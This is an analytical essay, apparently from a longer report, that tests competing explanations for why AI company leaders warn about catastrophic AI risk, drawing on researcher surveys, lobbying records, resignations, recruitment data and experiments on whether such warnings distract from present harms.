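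In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments submitted to 40 federal AI consultations to see whether businesses gained influence by overwhelming officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They did not study private meetings, where a company could share a draft bill without anyone else replying to it.

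### Applying the tests for capture

The companies' records differ on three of the tests that distinguish a wish for protection from a belief that a rule is necessary.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | Supported them in SB 53 | Altman favoured sparing small developers in 2023 | Opposed SB 1047 although it exempted small developers |
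| Duties beyond current practice | Accepted SB 1047 after changes; proposed a longer wait for all than it adopted itself | Opposed SB 1047; called for compulsory standards in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Outside power to inspect or penalise | Welcomed inspectors; tried to limit penalties and blocking | Asked for auditors; sought relief from state laws | Google signed the EU code; Meta refused |

Little in these companies' lobbying record suggests that they want rules to keep small competitors out. SB 53 contains large exemptions, which Anthropic supported, and no major developer has made removing them a public priority. Altman's 2023 request for licences fits that motive best, but OpenAI later campaigned against such requirements.

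The evidence that companies want to influence how regulators treat them is stronger. OpenAI asked for state laws to be pre-empted before anyone had designed a replacement, and Anthropic's private draft would have made models harder to block than its public proposal suggested. Both companies would have gained more predictable rules and faced less risk from a hostile official or state legislature. This lobbying is closer to what Wei's experts feared than to what Sacks alleged.

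Google and Meta have issued fewer warnings about AI's dangers than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, so OpenAI was not noticeably more willing to accept a binding law in 2024 despite its warnings. Anthropic, which also issued warnings, supported regulation more than the other three, but its support was weakest where a law would have given the government direct power over its models.

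## Explanations other than marketing and capture

The companies' lobbying shows which rules they prefer, but not whether their executives believe their own warnings. Alexander thinks they do, because experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and a plot to profit from fear would be "incredibly dumb".

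### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its 1,580 respondents had published at leading AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander says most were academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should be a higher priority.

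The 2023 survey in the same series asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

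AI Impacts sent the 2023 survey to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The results would overstate researchers' concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a very similar question.

Grace's team tried to avoid attracting mainly people interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. Respondents who had thought little about those effects gave the same median, 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce the result.

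Researchers appear much less worried about existential risk when the question is different. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, while 5% named hype and about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%, so non-response is a bigger concern than in Grace's survey.

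O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty, which is a fair criticism of the exact percentages. But the two surveys do not contradict each other, because someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

Alexander's claim requires a comparison of researchers inside and outside companies, which neither headline result provides. AI Impacts found in 2023 that academics and industry researchers both gave a median of at least 5%. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents agreed most, averaging 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Working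 in industry evidently did not make people more alarmed, though the sample included only about 18 industry respondents and few, if any, were executives.

Outside experts share the companies' worry, but it is probably too strong to say they are just as concerned. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is well above the median in the 2023 survey. More recent opinion may be closer to his. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

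Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. If profit made people predict catastrophe, LeCun would have more reason to predict it than the other two.

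Some outside organisations are less independent than they look. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Such groups would therefore gain if AI shares did well. This objection hardly applies to the thousands of academics in the surveys.

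### Beliefs older than the companies

Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, and Alexander adds evidence from Amodei's time at OpenAI. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei worried that competition would push safety aside and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs could avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

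The presentation is better evidence of sincerity than a public essay, because no customer or legislator was in the room. It also resembles Amodei's 2026 proposal for companies to slow down together. Anthropic's lead made that proposal commercially convenient, but Amodei had wanted something similar long before Anthropic existed.

Sam Altman's record is slightly less clear. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI was not founded until December, but by May he was proposing an AI lab to Elon Musk, so he may already have had one in mind when he wrote the post.

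Alexander's third argument, that the alleged plots would be bad business, is the weakest. Warnings have caused political trouble, and Anthropic toned them down for investors. But AI companies kept growing while issuing them, so the commercial cost may be small. Executives also sometimes pursue bad ideas, so a plan being bad for business is only modest evidence that nobody tried it.

### Sincere founders and the market

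Early statements show that Amodei did not invent his fears to promote Anthropic, but those fears could still be connected to its success. Investors and employees might favour founders who sincerely believe AI will be enormously powerful, and many people who believe this also find it frightening.

Suppose 100 people with equally good plans want to start an AI company, and 20 of them fear a catastrophe. If investors fund 30% of the worried founders and 10% of the others, worried founders run six of the 14 funded companies, or 43%, though they made up only 20% of the applicants. Their warnings are sincere, and none of them has adjusted a belief for money. Such warnings are common among the people running these companies because investors were more likely to fund founders who were already worried.

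A second kind of selection happens before founders seek funding. Some people who fear AI conclude that nobody should build it, so they do not start AI companies. Those who fear AI but do start companies are likely to think that careful people should build it first.

Alexander (2026) argues for that view in *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the opposite strategy. He would prefer a global pause. If governments cannot arrange one, he wants companies that take the danger seriously to build as large a lead as possible, use it for safety research, and release superintelligence only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. For example, a company six months ahead could study a very advanced model for up to six months before releasing it.

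Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts in practice to the more nationalistic argument for racing, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should go faster. He does not accuse Alexander of bad faith. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

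An executive can therefore sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still be too easily persuaded that the remedy is to keep building. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something like this in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He said that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay in front.

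The selection argument is plausible, but its supporters would need to show that worried founders raise money more easily than equally able founders who are not worried. Some evidence suggests otherwise. LeCun found investors without predicting disaster, and Alexander says that Brockman's business-minded faction at OpenAI usually defeated Amodei's. Selection may instead work through recruitment, if researchers who fear AI prefer to work for someone who shares their fear.

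### Resignations and forgone money

A few employees have given up money to warn the public. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so it is hard to read his warning as an attempt to promote OpenAI either.

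Coxon did not say how much he gave up, but Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars. As a rough comparison, another researcher, Andrew Ho, left OpenAI after eight months with equity worth $700,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). At that rate, Coxon would have earned about $350,000 in equity during his four months at Anthropic. His terms may have been much better, and Anthropic's value was rising fast, but much of any larger sum would have been pay for future work that he chose not to do.

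Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Alexander reports that refusing could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in equity. He refused, then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested equity, but he could not have counted on that when he decided.

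These actions are better evidence of belief than company statements because people who didn't believe in the danger would rarely take them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider believes in the danger. If 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers would sign an alarming statement, a signature raises that chance only to 60%. If 2% of believers and 0.1% of non-believers would give up a fortune to warn the public, doing so raises it to about 95%.

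In this example, few believers resign, so staying does not prove that worried employees are insincere. Some may think they can do more good inside, and others may want the money. People who leave can also gain fame, donations or a new career, which partly offsets the loss of their shares.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but critics mainly doubt the executives' sincerity. His account of them is useful because he had seen them in private. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than among colleagues. If he is right, the companies have been understating their leaders' fears.

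Statements from employees who stayed are weaker evidence. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but he did not have to give up any. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' open letter about slowing AI, so junior staff took little risk by adding their names.

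Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, gave a stronger warning than most. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company advertising itself as the careful one would not want its own expert to say this just before it sold shares.

### Attracting and keeping staff

A developer may warn of danger partly because its researchers expect it to. Economists have long argued that people accept lower pay for work they find worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each want $1 million a year from an ordinary AI company but would take $900,000 from one they thought responsible. The second company would save $100 million a year, even if its sales did not rise.

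In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people through two online labour markets and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those people asked for less pay, and the best workers responded most. But the jobs were short, and the message was about good works, whereas AI companies warn that their products might kill people.

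Data on job moves suggest that Anthropic does attract and keep staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were about eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

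These figures are consistent with a preference for a safety-minded employer, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were rising sharply in value. DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits, although its warnings were less prominent. To find out whether a reputation for safety holds down pay, researchers would need to compare the competing offers each person received and measure how much money they turned down.

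Staff can also influence a company's politics. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the political network that opposes strict AI rules. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he withdrew his support after a backlash. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and attributes the reversal to OpenAI's employees. An executive who needs these employees has a reason to voice their fears, whether or not he shares them.

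But warnings can drive staff away. A recruit who joins a company because it takes the risk of extinction seriously may resign if it keeps racing to develop AI, as Coxon did. A reputation for safety therefore helps a company keep its staff only while they believe it acts on its warnings.

### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Military AI systems "are already used to kill people", Shoker told the Associated Press.

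This explanation of motive fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic argued publicly with the Pentagon about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the subjects it should have avoided if it wanted to distract people. The Associated Press story also lists hacking incidents as something companies would rather not discuss, but Amodei used the attack on Hugging Face as a main argument for slowing down.

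In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

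Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks.

The experiments could not show what happens after months of alarming news, and a survey lets people express concern about everything at once. A poll taken after the warnings of September 2026 suggests that present-day concerns persisted. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The poll is weaker evidence than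 the experiments because concern about jobs might have been even higher without the warnings.

Legislators could be distracted even if the public is not, because their time is limited. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, three on present harms and one on catastrophe. If warnings persuade it to hold ten, with four on present harms, the share on present harms falls from 75% to 40%, but their number rises from three to four. If the committee can hold only four, each extra hearing on catastrophe replaces one on present harms.

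The effect on legislators therefore depends on whether warnings bring AI more attention or redirect it from one kind of harm to another. The European Commission's change of emphasis in 2023 looks like redirection, though other pressures could have caused it. In the United States, data centres became a prominent issue in the 2026 elections despite the talk of extinction. A proper test would count bills, hearings and enforcement budgets for each kind of harm before and after major warnings, and compare the changes with those for technologies that had no such warnings.

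### Legal caution

Companies issue some warnings for legal reasons. American courts generally expect manufacturers to warn users about foreseeable dangers that the users can avoid, so an AI developer may reduce its liability by telling hospitals not to rely on its chatbot for drug doses. Disclosure laws and the rules for prospectuses also require companies to describe certain risks.

Concern about liability explains much of the cautious language in system cards and terms of use, but not the predictions of human extinction. Such predictions give customers nothing to act on and don't protect strangers whom the product harms. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that such statements could be used against it in court. A lawyer who cared only about liability would probably have advised Amodei and Altman not to write their essays. Both men also started predicting disaster years before any AI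 safety law required disclosure.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations can be true at once because people in a company have different motives. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, for instance, its security researchers may have feared misuse, its lawyers may have worried about liability, its recruiters may have welcomed the reputation for caution, and its sales staff may have been pleased with the publicity. A single executive can also have several of these motives and may not know which matters most.

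Selection fits particularly well with sincere belief because it allows a warning to be both honest and profitable, so proof of either would not rule out the other. The same is largely true of the recruitment explanation if worried leaders attract worried staff, who then press them to keep speaking out.

Other combinations are harder to defend. A company cannot easily use warnings of extinction to distract people from its hacking incidents while citing those incidents as evidence of the danger. Legal caution also conflicts with marketing, since lawyers prefer dull, qualified language and advertisers want something memorable. And executives who privately thought the danger was imaginary could not be sincere, however useful their warnings were. Amodei's record since 2013 makes it hard to believe that he privately thinks so, but it is little evidence about executives who began to warn only after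 they had something to sell.
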